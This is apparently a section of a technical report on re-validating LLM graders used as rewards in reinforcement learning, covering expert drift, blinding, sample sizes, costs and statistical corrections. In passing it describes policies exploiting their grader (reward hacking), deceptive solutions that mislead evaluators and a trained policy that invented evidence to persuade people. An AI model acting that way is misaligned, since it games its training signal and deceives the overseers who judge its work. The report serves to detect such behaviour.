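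Some evidence supports checking claims one by one. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of the deceptive math solutions. Over the rounds, the average score rose because more of each solution was sound, but the lowest score stayed very low, so a reader who looked at each step separately could still see the flaw. Experts should therefore report the worst claim in an answer as well as their general impression. Some of this checking needs no expertise. For example, a program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, which is how the corrected setup by Chandna and colleagues labeled quotations. This check would catch invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context, and no check of individual claims will reveal what an answer left out.

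A second expert helps less than one might expect. If each expert independently spots a convincing error one time in three, both will miss it 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), compared with 67% for one expert alone. If detecting the error requires a source that neither has, the second expert adds nothing. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, most evaluators became less accurate, so a second opinion from the same group would often have repeated the first.

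The usual way of settling disputes makes this worse, because the adjudicator sees only the criteria on which people disagree. In the example at the start of this section, the grader and the expert agree on 76 passes at the later checkpoint. Of these, 16 are wrong, and none of the 16 would reach the adjudicator. If the adjudicator instead rechecks a random 40 of the agreed passes with full access to sources, about 8 should be wrong, compared with 1 or 2 at step 0. This audit would expose the shared error, which none of the agreement measures in the table do. Of all these remedies, it probably gives the most benefit for the effort, provided the adjudicator has something the first expert lacked, such as time, records or the cited papers.

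Another option is to train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. In the same math study, one version of the policy was rewarded for correct solutions that the small model scored highly. Its solutions became easier for contractors to judge over successive rounds, but it solved fewer problems than the version trained on correctness alone. The method needs known answers during training, which most rubric tasks lack.

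Model assistants, which are appealing because experts' time is scarce, can be misled by the same answers as the experts. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave models false claims with fabricated supporting evidence. At the hardest level, GPT-5 recognized 95% of the claims as false when it saw no such evidence, 39% after one round of it and 25% after five. The trained reading policy also used invented evidence to persuade people. An assistant may also share the grader's errors, as the model panels in earlier sections did, and its opinion would then move the expert's judgment toward the grader's.

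It is safer to use an assistant to fetch things that experts can judge for themselves, such as the cited paper, the relevant line of a guideline or the output of a program. Experts should record a verdict before they see any opinion from the model. Researchers can then compare verdicts on the known-answer items before and after assistance, and drop the assistant if it leads experts to accept more wrong answers.

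## Keeping expert grades comparable from one checkpoint to the next

If experts become stricter between two rounds of marking, the policy can appear to have learned to exploit the grader. Criteria that both the experts and the grader passed in the first round become false positives in the second, so agreement falls even though the grader is no less accurate. If the experts become more lenient, real exploitation can go unnoticed. In both cases, the same expert would mark the same answer differently at different times. This is a separate problem from answers that persuade experts of something false.

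### Drift among examiners

Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because large examinations need many people to mark essays over days or years. Rater drift is a change over time in how severely or consistently someone marks. Quellmalz (1980) distinguished a marker's gradual departure from the agreed criteria within a session from differences between sessions in how markers apply them (*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*). Both can affect a re-validation in which experts grade checkpoints in order.

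Congdon and McQueen (2000) reported that individual markers' severity changed over time. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam for American high-school students. They found that some markers' accuracy changed as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the score categories. It is fairly easy to correct for an expert who has only become stricter. An expert who makes more mistakes in both directions is harder to spot, because their agreement with the grader drops while the share of criteria they mark as met may stay the same.

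Measuring each expert's severity once, at step 0, and adjusting all later marks by that amount is not enough, because severity can change over time. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of adjustment on four components of a clinical skills exam for US medical licensing. It found that the adjustments could lose much of their value over months and in some cases became counterproductive. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and also found that individuals' severity and consistency were unstable and difficult to predict from one year to the next.

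Drift can be too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that marking was stable in mathematics, became slightly stricter for short English answers, and became stricter on some essay traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But a large program has many markers, and their individual changes partly cancel out. Drift may matter more in a re-validation, which may use only three or four experts to detect a change of a few percentage points.

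### Contrast, anchoring and expectation

An expert's grade can also depend on what they have just read. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment that found a contrast effect, in which college students gave mediocre essays significantly higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of clinical exams, reports the same effect for borderline candidates and adds that examiners don't realize how susceptible they are.

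The contrast effect isn't universal. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found no support for it in its own clinical exam data, and *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found the opposite, assimilation, in which a mark moves toward the one before it. If experts read checkpoints in order and the answers improve, contrast would exaggerate the improvement and assimilation would hide some of it. Researchers who don't know the direction of the effect can't subtract it, but they can shuffle the answers so that, on average, those from every checkpoint follow the same mixture of answers.

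Anchoring occurs when an earlier impression or a displayed number biases a later judgment. The grader's verdict is the most damaging anchor in a re-validation, because re-validation measures experts' agreement with that verdict. An expert who sees it may accept it when the answer is long and the criterion is tedious to check. Since training often lengthens answers, agreement could then rise over a run just because the experts had begun to rely on the grader.

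Experts form expectations about answers when they know which checkpoint is later. An expert who assumes that training improves answers may give the later ones the benefit of the doubt, while one who has been told about reward hacking may search them harder for faults.

### How drug trials read medical images

Drug trials face a similar problem when specialists compare scans taken before and after treatment. In its nonbinding recommendations, *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), the US FDA expects the people reading the scans not to know which treatment a patient received. For some diseases, it says they also shouldn't know the date of a scan or what earlier scans showed.

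The guidance describes several ways to present the images. In one, the reader sees a patient's scans from a single date mixed at random with those of many other patients. In another, the reader assesses a patient's scans in random order, locks the results, and then sees the scans again in chronological order, with any changes to the assessment recorded. FDA also notes that readers' performance often changes during a trial, and suggests mixing test images with the trial's own to detect this.

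*Assessment of radiographic progression in the spines of patients with ankylosing spondylitis* used this kind of blinding to compare patients taking the drug adalimumab with patients from a separate cohort. The team combined and shuffled the X-rays from both groups. The two readers didn't know the group, the treatment or the order in which the X-rays were taken, so any change in their standards should have affected both groups about equally.

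Hiding the order can also help experts judge quality without being influenced by which item came later. In *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs*, a study of rheumatoid arthritis, readers agreed on whether one film was better, worse or unchanged in 77% of cases, but on the correct time order in only 58%. Readers who knew the order might have assumed that the later film showed more damage.

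### One batch in random order

The safest design for a re-validation is to save answers from every chosen checkpoint and have experts mark them all together once training ends:

1. Give each answer a random code. Remove the checkpoint, the training step, the reward and the grader's verdicts from everything the experts can see, including file names.
2. Put all the answers in one batch and shuffle it separately for each expert, keeping answers to the same prompt well apart.
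3. Give every expert the same proportion of answers from each checkpoint. Otherwise a strict expert who happens to get most of the late answers will create a trend.
4. Lock each verdict when the expert submits it, and keep sessions short. The readers in *Reproducibility and sensitivity to change of various methods*, a study of hip X-rays, never worked for more than two hours without a break.
5. Don't tell the experts whether the team expects improvement or exploitation. In one part of the arthritis study, the readers didn't know that its purpose was to assess repair.

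Experts' grading standards will still drift as they work through the batch, but the drift will affect all checkpoints about equally. It makes the results noisier without creating a trend across checkpoints.

Experts can also compare two answers to the same prompt, one from step 0 and one from a later checkpoint, and choose the better one. This removes most of the effect of severity, because a strict expert is strict with both answers. The expert's expectations about later checkpoints can still affect the choice if the expert can tell which answer is newer.

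### When grading has to happen in rounds

If experts grade outputs from all the checkpoints in a single batch, there are no results until the run is over. Teams that want to act on the results during training have to grade in rounds and measure how much the experts' standards change from one round to the next.

Repeated school tests keep scores comparable by marking old answers again. The US national assessment, NAEP, has current markers re-score a set of responses from a previous assessment and compares the new scores with the original ones. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test in which researchers re-scored the first year's responses and adjusted for the change in markers before comparing the years.

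For a re-validation, the equivalent is to hide the same set of step 0 answers, under new codes, among the new answers in each round. Researchers should keep the grader's original verdicts on these repeats. If they ran the grader again, some verdicts would flip by chance, as Hisada and colleagues found, and the comparison would no longer reflect only changes in the experts' grading.

Here is an invented example with counts per 100 criteria. For simplicity, the repeats include every step 0 answer.

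| | Step 0, first round | Step 0, marked again in second round | Later checkpoint, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark as met | 52 | 46 | 60 |
| False positives | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| False negatives | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both mark as not met | 36 | 37 | 20 |
| Met, per grader | 60 | 60 | 78 |
| Met, per experts | 56 | 49 | 62 |
| **Agreement** | 88% | 83% | 80% |

Without the repeats, agreement would seem to fall by 8 points, from 88% to 80%. But agreement on the unchanged step 0 answers also fell by 5 points, because the experts became stricter. Subtracting those 5 points leaves a fall of 3. The stricter grading also hid some of the improvement in the experts' pass rate, which seems to rise by only 6 points, from 56% to 62%, but rose by 13 points by their second-round standard.

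The subtraction assumes that stricter marking affects agreement on old and new answers equally, which may not be true. In the second round, the experts failed 6 of the 52 step 0 criteria that they and the grader had both passed, and 1 of the 4 that only they had passed. The later answers have more joint passes, so stricter marking can lower agreement more there. If the experts overturned the same proportion of each group on the later answers, they would have agreed with the grader on about 87% of those criteria by their original standard, and the fall would be about 1 point instead of 3. Each figure follows from a different reading of the rubric, and the people who wrote the criteria can look at the changed verdicts to decide which reading they intended.

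The correction also has sampling error. With 400 repeated criteria, the standard error of the 5-point shift would be about 1.3 points if verdicts were independent, and larger in practice. Researchers should measure the shift again in every round, because the adjustments tested by Harik and colleagues could go out of date quickly. They should also calculate it for each expert, because if one becomes stricter and another more lenient, the changes could cancel out in the average.

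An expert who recognizes an answer may also repeat the old verdict from memory, which would make the marking look steadier than it is. The hip study left at least 15 days between readings and gave each film a new code the second time. Experts might need a longer gap to forget a memorable mistake in a written answer.

### Choosing which answers to repeat

Repeating equal numbers of criteria that an expert marked as met and as not met can make the expert's standards seem to drift when they haven't. Researchers may choose equal numbers because failures are rare at late checkpoints and they want to study them. Suppose answers truly meet 80% of criteria, and an expert gives the right verdict 90% of the time in both rounds. Researchers pick 50 criteria that the expert marked as met and 50 marked as not met. In the second round, the expert will mark about 61 of the 100 as met, and will seem to have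 become 11 points more lenient. This happens because almost a third of the original "not met" verdicts were mistakes, and the expert gets most of those right the second time. In a random sample, the expert would mark about 74 of 100 as met in both rounds, because changes from "met" to "not met" balance changes the other way.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, used simulated exam scores to study rater drift. A standard statistical test comparing the old and new scores was reliable when the re-scored responses had the same mix of scores as the original set, but it indicated drift far too often when they included equal numbers from each score level.

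They recommend a comparison that works for either selection method, provided that some responses had two markers in the first round. Researchers first measure how often a second expert in that round passed criteria that the first expert had failed. This is how often verdicts differ without any drift, about 35% in the example above. If experts in a later round pass a similar share of the criteria that the first expert failed, their standards probably haven't changed. Researchers then do the same for the criteria that the first expert passed, and combine the results. In the simulations, this method falsely detected drift about 1–2% of the time on average, but with 50 re-scored responses it often missed moderate shifts.

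Researchers can also reweight the repeats to match the original mix of verdicts. According to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time (2022)*, this corrects the expected value of the agreement rate but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests will work. A simple random sample of earlier answers avoids the problem, and researchers can mark extra failures separately if they want to study them.

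### A blind validation from 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give an example of blinding in practice. They trained 11 models with GRPO for 300 steps in three simulated settings where a chatbot gave therapy-style support, gave personal advice or answered political questions. One language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. A second, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how harmful each answer was, based on whether it encouraged risky behavior or echoed the user's politics. Humans checked this second model's ratings, so they were testing a grader that the policies had not trained against.

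The three researchers each rated 150 answers from 1 to 5, using the same definitions of harm as the model. They saw only the user's message and the answer, not the policy's name, the training step or the model's score. Answers from after step 210 were three times as likely to be in the sample. To compare the model with a person, the team compared each researcher's ratings, and then the model's, with the average of the other two researchers' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.807 for the researchers and 0.786 for the model.

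By that measure, the model did almost as well as a person, but the result varied by setting. In personal advice, alpha was 0.640 for the model and 0.796 for the researchers, partly because the model rated harm lower on average (2.5, compared with the researchers' 3.3). In political questions, the model had the higher alpha. The team warns that values based on 50 answers per setting are noisy, and that pooling the settings raises alpha by widening the range of scores.

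Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the model's leniency doesn't affect their main results, which depend on the difference in harm between two kinds of simulated user. An error that was the same for both would cancel out. But 142 of the 150 answers were to users whose feedback could reward harmful answers, and only 8 were to the comparison group, so the check can't show that the error was the same.

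The team also pooled answers from different training steps and doesn't report agreement for early and late answers separately, so the published figures can't show whether the model became less accurate as training went on. The design does rule out some obvious sources of expectation. A re-validation could use the same blinding with equal numbers of answers from each checkpoint, and report agreement separately for each.

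### What blinding can't hide

Hiding the checkpoint number does little if experts can infer it from the answer. When training makes answers several times as long, experts will soon notice the difference. The FDA warns trial designers about the same problem in images, where a visible feature can reveal what the blinding is supposed to hide.

Smaller clues may be enough for raters to recognize answers from late checkpoints. Eshuijs and colleagues predicted reward first from the harm rating alone, and then with simple text features added, such as cautious phrases, questions to the user and advice to see a professional. The added features raised the share of the variation in reward that they could explain from 29% to 48% for personal advice and from 5% to 24% for therapy. Training favors whatever earns reward, so features like these could easily become more or less common over a run. The researchers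 who rated the answers knew what the study was about and might have recognized some of the late ones.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking experts, after they lock their marks, to guess whether each answer came from early or late in training. If early and late answers are equally common and the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A much higher rate shows that experts could tell early answers from late ones, but not that this influenced their marks. They may have recognized late answers by the faults they were supposed to find.

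Adding decoys to the batch makes it harder for experts to guess which checkpoint an answer came from. The decoys could be long answers that the untrained policy wrote when told to be thorough, or heavily formatted answers from another model. Length would then be a weaker sign of a late checkpoint. Grading decoys takes expert time, but the answers under study stay unchanged.

The other option is to normalize the style by stripping the formatting or having a model rewrite every answer to a similar length. Showing all answers in the same font is harmless, but shortening them can hide excessive length, which may be the fault that training introduced. For example, a summary of the very long reply about a baby's fever might pass the wordiness criterion that the original failed.

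A rewrite can also hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader gave credit for a statement that the answer only seemed to imply, and the rewriting model makes that statement explicit, the expert will pass the criterion too and the results won't show the false positive. Experts should therefore give their main verdicts on the original text. Normalized copies are more useful in a separate test of whether style misleads experts, like the tests in the previous section.

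## How many checkpoints and answers to grade, and what it costs

Before experts can grade a shuffled batch, researchers have to decide which checkpoints, which prompts and how many answers to include. Saving checkpoints and answers costs little compared with grading, so a team can save many of both during the run and choose what to grade later.

### Which checkpoints

The simplest choice is to space checkpoints evenly by training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues had models grade answers every 20 steps for 600 steps. Experts could probably grade only five or six of those checkpoints, which leaves gaps of 120 to 150 steps. Answers can change a lot within a gap that long. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps.

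Spacing by reward means grading a checkpoint each time the reward has risen by a set amount. This puts more checkpoints where the grader's verdicts change quickly, but it selects few once the reward levels off. In the largest medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the training reward averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, so this rule would select almost no checkpoints from that period, when the reference grader's score was declining.

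Spacing checkpoints by KL divergence from the starting model avoids that problem, because KL depends on the policy's probabilities and not on any grader. Gao and colleagues' curves use d, the square root of the divergence, so equal steps in d are a natural choice. However, KL also counts harmless changes, so a policy that starts doing its arithmetic in Chinese moves far from the starting model without getting worse.

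Gao and colleagues' formula also indicates how precisely a team needs to locate the peak in quality. If a checkpoint's d is x times the value at the peak, its share of the peak's improvement over the starting model is

x(1 − ln x)

When d is 20% below or above its value at the peak, the formula gives about 98% of the peak reward. At half the peak's d it gives 85%, and at double it gives 61%. The formula describes learned reward models, but if rubric training behaves similarly, a rough estimate of the peak's location is good enough.

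This favors a coarse pass followed by a finer one. Experts could grade steps 0, 150, 300, 450 and 600, then add 225 and 375 if their overall grades are highest at 300, for a total of seven checkpoints instead of 31. But noise in the first-pass grades can lead experts to grade the wrong part of the run in the second. The second pass also needs to repeat some answers from the first to check whether the experts' standards have changed.

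A reference panel can do the coarse pass instead, since it is cheap enough to run on every saved checkpoint. Experts then grade step 0, a checkpoint on each side of the peak in the panel's scores, and the last checkpoint. They should also grade one or two checkpoints that the team chose without looking at the panel's scores, in case the panel shares the grader's errors.

If the decline is steady, grading only the first and last checkpoints is the most efficient way to estimate its slope. Five evenly spaced checkpoints need twice as many answers in total for an equally precise estimate. But with only two checkpoints, you can't tell a steady decline from a rise followed by a fall, so the extra answers are usually worth paying for.

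### Which prompts

Experts should grade answers to both held-out and training prompts, because the memorized errors that Yue and Vance found mostly don't show up on new questions. If the grader's agreement with experts falls only on training prompts, memorized errors are the likely cause. If it falls on both, the policy has probably picked up a more general habit, such as making unsupported claims.

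The training prompts must be ones the policy has already trained on. The 600 steps in *Rubric Dropout* covered about 1.3 passes through the data, so at step 240 the policy had seen only about half of its training prompts, and the rest were still effectively held out. Choosing prompts from the first few batches avoids this problem. Researchers should also record how many times the policy has trained on each prompt.

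Prompts should also cover each main kind of question separately. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in quality on only one topic. A cheap model scored every answer and a stronger one scored a sample. A test that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the stronger model scored 30% of answers, but a separate test for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates.

Dividing the prompts by difficulty is also useful. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, ranked questions by each model's score and divided them into low, medium and high groups before sampling for human graders. A re-validation should rank the prompts only once, at step 0, because ranking them again at every checkpoint would change which prompts are in the "hard" group.

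### How many answers

Suppose agreement falls from a to b. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent verdicts needed at each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

For a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, this gives about 247. Verdicts on the same answer aren't independent, though. With m criteria per answer and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the number needed grows by a factor of

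1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten criteria and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. A team should estimate its own correlation from a pilot.

| Fall in agreement | Independent verdicts | Verdicts, ten per answer | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.65 | 70 | 133 | 14 |
| 0.85 to 0.75 | 247 | 470 | 47 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 903 | 1,715 | 172 |

Many one-time validations are too small to detect modest falls in agreement between checkpoints. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, checked its grader on 200 criteria and found 89.5% agreement with one of its two human reviewers. A check of that size at each checkpoint would reliably detect a fall of 10 percentage points if the verdicts were independent, but not a fall of 5.

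Only criteria that experts mark as not met count toward specificity. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.6 takes about 79 such criteria per checkpoint, so more answers need to be graded as failures become rarer.

| Share of criteria met | Criteria to mark | Answers, ten criteria each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 158 | 16 |
| 80% | 395 | 40 |
| 90% | 790 | 79 |
| 95% | 1,580 | 158 |

These figures leave out correlation within answers. Accounting for it would raise the first row to about 23 answers but barely change the last row, where few answers contain more than one failure.

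Longer rubrics pose another choice, since experts could mark all the criteria or only a random selection. For a given amount of expert time, agreement estimates are most precise when the number of criteria per answer is about

√[(reading time / time per criterion) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If an answer takes ten minutes to read and each criterion takes one minute to mark, it is best to mark nine or ten criteria per answer. When the correlation is higher, it is better to read more answers and mark fewer criteria on each.

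Comparing several checkpoints with step 0 requires still more verdicts. With five comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 23%. Testing each at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of verdicts needed from 247 to 368. False alarms are even more likely for teams that test again after every new label. When Li applied a standard test this way to streams in which nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of them.

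Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the numbers. Some criteria are hard to grade in any answer, and in a comparison on the same prompts that difficulty partly cancels out. If r is the correlation between agreement on a criterion at one checkpoint and agreement on it at the other, the bracket in the formula for n becomes

a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2r√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

The number of verdicts falls from 247 to about 175 if r is 0.3 and to 126 if r is 0.5. The reduction is smaller for specificity, because a criterion contributes to both checkpoints only if both answers fail it, and there are fewer such pairs when the policy is improving.

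### What experts cost

The cost of the experts' time is

checkpoints × answers per checkpoint × hours per answer × hourly pay × graders per answer

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) puts the cost of grading one round of exams for 36 students at $750, with two graders each spending 25 minutes per student at $25 an hour. Subject experts cost more. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) cites pay of about $100 an hour for the domain experts who wrote and checked questions for GPQA, a science benchmark.

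No project seems to have published both what it paid experts to grade answers and how long the grading took. The best-documented costs are for a related task, producing the rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost $29.50 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. Marking an answer against an existing rubric may be quicker. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes. Grading can also take much longer. Experts in *GDPval* (2025) compared finished pieces of professional work, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

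The next table applies these times to a re-validation with six checkpoints. At each checkpoint, two experts grade each of 47 answers to training prompts and 47 answers to held-out prompts. This makes 1,128 grades in total, and the experts are paid $100 an hour.

| Time per marking | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 minutes | 88 | $8,800 |
| 17.7 minutes | 333 | $33,300 |
| 60 minutes | 1,128 | $112,800 |

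Having a second expert mark every answer accounts for half of each cost estimate. In *SteuerLLM*, only about a fifth of the statements were marked by all three graders, to keep the workload feasible. If a second expert marks a fifth of the answers here, the middle estimate drops to about $20,000, but the estimate of how far experts agree becomes less precise.

Expert time may be harder to find than money. The clinicians in the rubric project each worked an average of about nine hours a month over five months. At that pace, three experts would need about a year to supply 333 hours.

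### What a stronger model costs

*Rubric Dropout* gives list prices for its two graders. The training grader, GPT-4o-mini, costs $0.15 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $0.60 per million output tokens. The reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs $3 and $15, or 20 and 25 times as much. If grading an answer takes 3,000 input and 500 output tokens, grading all 564 answers in the example would cost about $9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42 cents with GPT-4o-mini.

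Models also grade quickly. The grader Hisada and colleagues ran on a single GPU marked about 7,300 criteria an hour, so it would finish the 5,640 criteria here in under an hour.

The price difference between the two models matters much more for the reward itself. A run of 600 steps with 1,000 answers per step would cost about $450 to grade with GPT-4o-mini and $9,900 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li describes a compromise for monitoring, in which the cheap model scores everything and the strong one scores a random share. As a fraction of the cost of using the strong model throughout, this costs

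(cheap price / strong price) + share scored by the strong model

With a price ratio of 1 to 20 and a 30% share, the fraction is 0.35.

### A screen before the experts

Expert marks on saved answers can be reused to test a new grader, but they don't apply to a new policy's answers or a rewritten rubric. Experts therefore can't keep up with every change during development. Some teams use cheaper checks to decide what experts should review. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a coach for dental hygiene students, sends a model grader to expert review only if its scores are usable, consistent with those of other graders, and free of detectable favoritism toward models from its own family.

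Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on language models built at Thomson Reuters for legal and tax work, use a screen that needs only the grader itself. It scores several answers to each prompt, and scores each answer several times. The team then calculates

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = A / B − 1

where A is the variance of single scores across answers to the same prompt and B is the variance of repeated scores for the same answer. If A is 0.05 and B is 0.01, the ratio is 2. If the grader's scores have nothing to do with what the answers contain, A and B are about equal and the ratio is close to zero.

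The team used the ratio to reject grader settings in which noise obscured the differences between answers. The settings included the choice of model, its instructions and the number of criteria per call. The ratio also helped predict which rewards would rise during training, though the report calls it "an imperfect diagnostic".

The ratio's main limitation is that a grader can be consistent and wrong, as the one in *PROBE* was, so a high ratio cannot replace expert marks. A falling ratio during training is more informative, because it means noise makes up more of the reward. This can happen without any change in the grader if the policy's answers become more alike.

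### Choosing which criteria experts mark

Experts can learn more about the grader's mistakes by concentrating on criteria where the panel disagrees with it. This biases the results unless each verdict is weighted by one over its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (error / chance of selection)

where N is the number of criteria in the pool, the sum runs over those the experts marked, and "error" is 1 if the grader was wrong and 0 if it was right.

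In an earlier example, the training grader passed 1,000 criteria and the panel rejected 300 of them. Experts would reject 240 of those 300 and 105 of the other 700, so the true error rate is 34.5%. Suppose the experts mark only 150 of the 300, rejecting 120, and 100 of the 700, rejecting 15. Without weights, the error rate appears to be 135/250, or 54%. With weights of 2 (300/150) and 7 (700/100), it is (120 × 2 + 15 × 7)/1,000, or 34.5%.

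Oversampling disputed criteria doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Here are the standard errors for three ways to spend 250 expert verdicts, if errors are independent:

| Experts mark | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 250 criteria at random | 3.0 points |
| 150 disputed, 100 undisputed | 2.8 points |
| 75 disputed, 175 undisputed (their natural shares) | 2.5 points |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the undisputed criteria, because there are more of them and 15% are wrong. The best allocation is proportional to each group's size times √[e(1 − e)], where e is the group's error rate. If experts rejected only 2% of the undisputed criteria and half of the disputed ones, the 150–100 split would be almost ideal. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, similarly found that methods that request labels where a model is least certain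 tended to give the narrowest confidence intervals when the chance of requesting a label was nearly constant.

The method fails if some criteria have no chance of being selected, because weighting can't account for errors in criteria that experts never check. Very small chances are also a problem. If experts mark only 10 of the 700 undisputed criteria, each rejection counts as 70 and moves the estimate by 7 points.

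Disputed criteria are still the best place to look for the kinds of error the grader makes. After drawing a proportional sample to estimate the error rate, a team can mark extra disputed criteria for this purpose.

### Combining expert and panel verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from a model's verdicts on a large sample and uses expert verdicts on a smaller one to correct them:

estimate = panel's rate on the large sample + (experts' rate − panel's rate on the small sample)

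In the same example, the panel rejects 30% of the 1,000 criteria. If experts mark a random 250 and reject 36% of them, and the panel rejects 32% of the same 250, the estimate is 30 + (36 − 32), or 34%. The panel's higher rejection rate on the sample shows that the sample contains slightly too many bad criteria, so the formula lowers the experts' 36% by 2 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, however inaccurate the model.

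Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many labels it saves. If the large sample has N items and the small one n, the variance of the estimate is

Var(panel's verdict) / N + Var(expert's verdict − panel's verdict) / n

A tuned version gives the panel's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. With a very large N, it reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the panel's verdicts explain. In the example, R² is 0.39, so the experts would need to mark about 39% fewer criteria.

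The reduction in expert labels depends on the quantity being estimated, the share of criteria that experts would mark as met. For a panel whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the reduction is 36% when that share is 50%, but only 17% when it is 90%. The method therefore helps less late in training, when more criteria tend to be met and a re-validation tends to need the most labels.

It requires both samples to come from the same population, which for re-validation means answers from the same checkpoint. A correction measured at step 0 is therefore not guaranteed to hold at step 400.

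### Why old error rates can't correct new answers

Reusing the step 0 error rates is tempting because it would make later expert grading unnecessary. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

share truly met = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

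They describe it as unbiased even when the scored answers differ from those that people labeled. This holds if only the share of good answers differs, but not if the grader's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

In this invented example, the grader has a sensitivity of 90% at every checkpoint. Its specificity is 80% at step 0, where it overstates the experts' pass rate by 5 percentage points.

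| | Grader's pass rate | Corrected by −5 points | Corrected with step 0 error rates | Experts' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Later, same error rates | 83% | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Later, specificity now 40% | 87% | 82% | 96% | 90% |

Subtracting a fixed 5 points, which is prediction-powered inference with an outdated correction, already fails in the second row. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for the change in prevalence but not the change in specificity, so in the third row it gives 6 points of improvement that didn't happen, and no one could detect the mistake from the grader's output alone. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same condition for comparing two models through one grader, which is that the grader must be equally accurate on both models' outputs. Two checkpoints count as two models, and re-validation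 tests whether the condition holds for them.

With new labels from each checkpoint, the formula is valid but can be imprecise. It divides by Youden's J, so a given uncertainty in the pass rate affects the result more than twice as much when J is 0.3 as when it is 0.7. Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, split equally between good and bad answers, for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of answers.

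### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

When labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can come out implausibly high or low. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit this by allowing only error rates within certain bounds. In the terms used here, their method chooses the prevalence p, the sensitivity and the specificity that maximize

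TP log(p × sensitivity) + FN log(p × (1 − sensitivity)) + FP log((1 − p) × (1 − specificity)) + TN log((1 − p) × specificity) + M log g + F log(1 − g)

The first four terms use the counts from criteria that both the experts and the grader marked. The last two use criteria that only the grader marked, where M is the number it marked as met and F is the number it marked as not met. They also use g, the pass rate implied by the three estimates, which equals (1 − specificity) + J × p.

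The bounds come from the expert labels. If the grader caught 63 of 79 failures, the method would limit the grader's specificity to between roughly 74% and 84%, a 75% credible interval. The interval narrows with more labels. In the team's tests, the bounds reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't divide the answers into groups. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

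Bounds that exclude the true error rate bias the estimate, and adding more of the grader's verdicts doesn't remove that bias. The method also assumes that both sets of answers come from the same model. If a team keeps the step 0 bounds of 74% to 84% and the grader's specificity has since fallen to 40%, the estimate still can't go below 74%, so the method would miss the change that the experts were hired to look for.

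## Using measured disagreement to stop training or choose a checkpoint

Expert grades can help a team decide whether to keep training and, afterwards, which saved checkpoint to use. Stopping too early is the harder mistake to correct, because the team doesn't find out what further training would have done. A team that trains for too long can go back to an earlier checkpoint, losing only time and compute.

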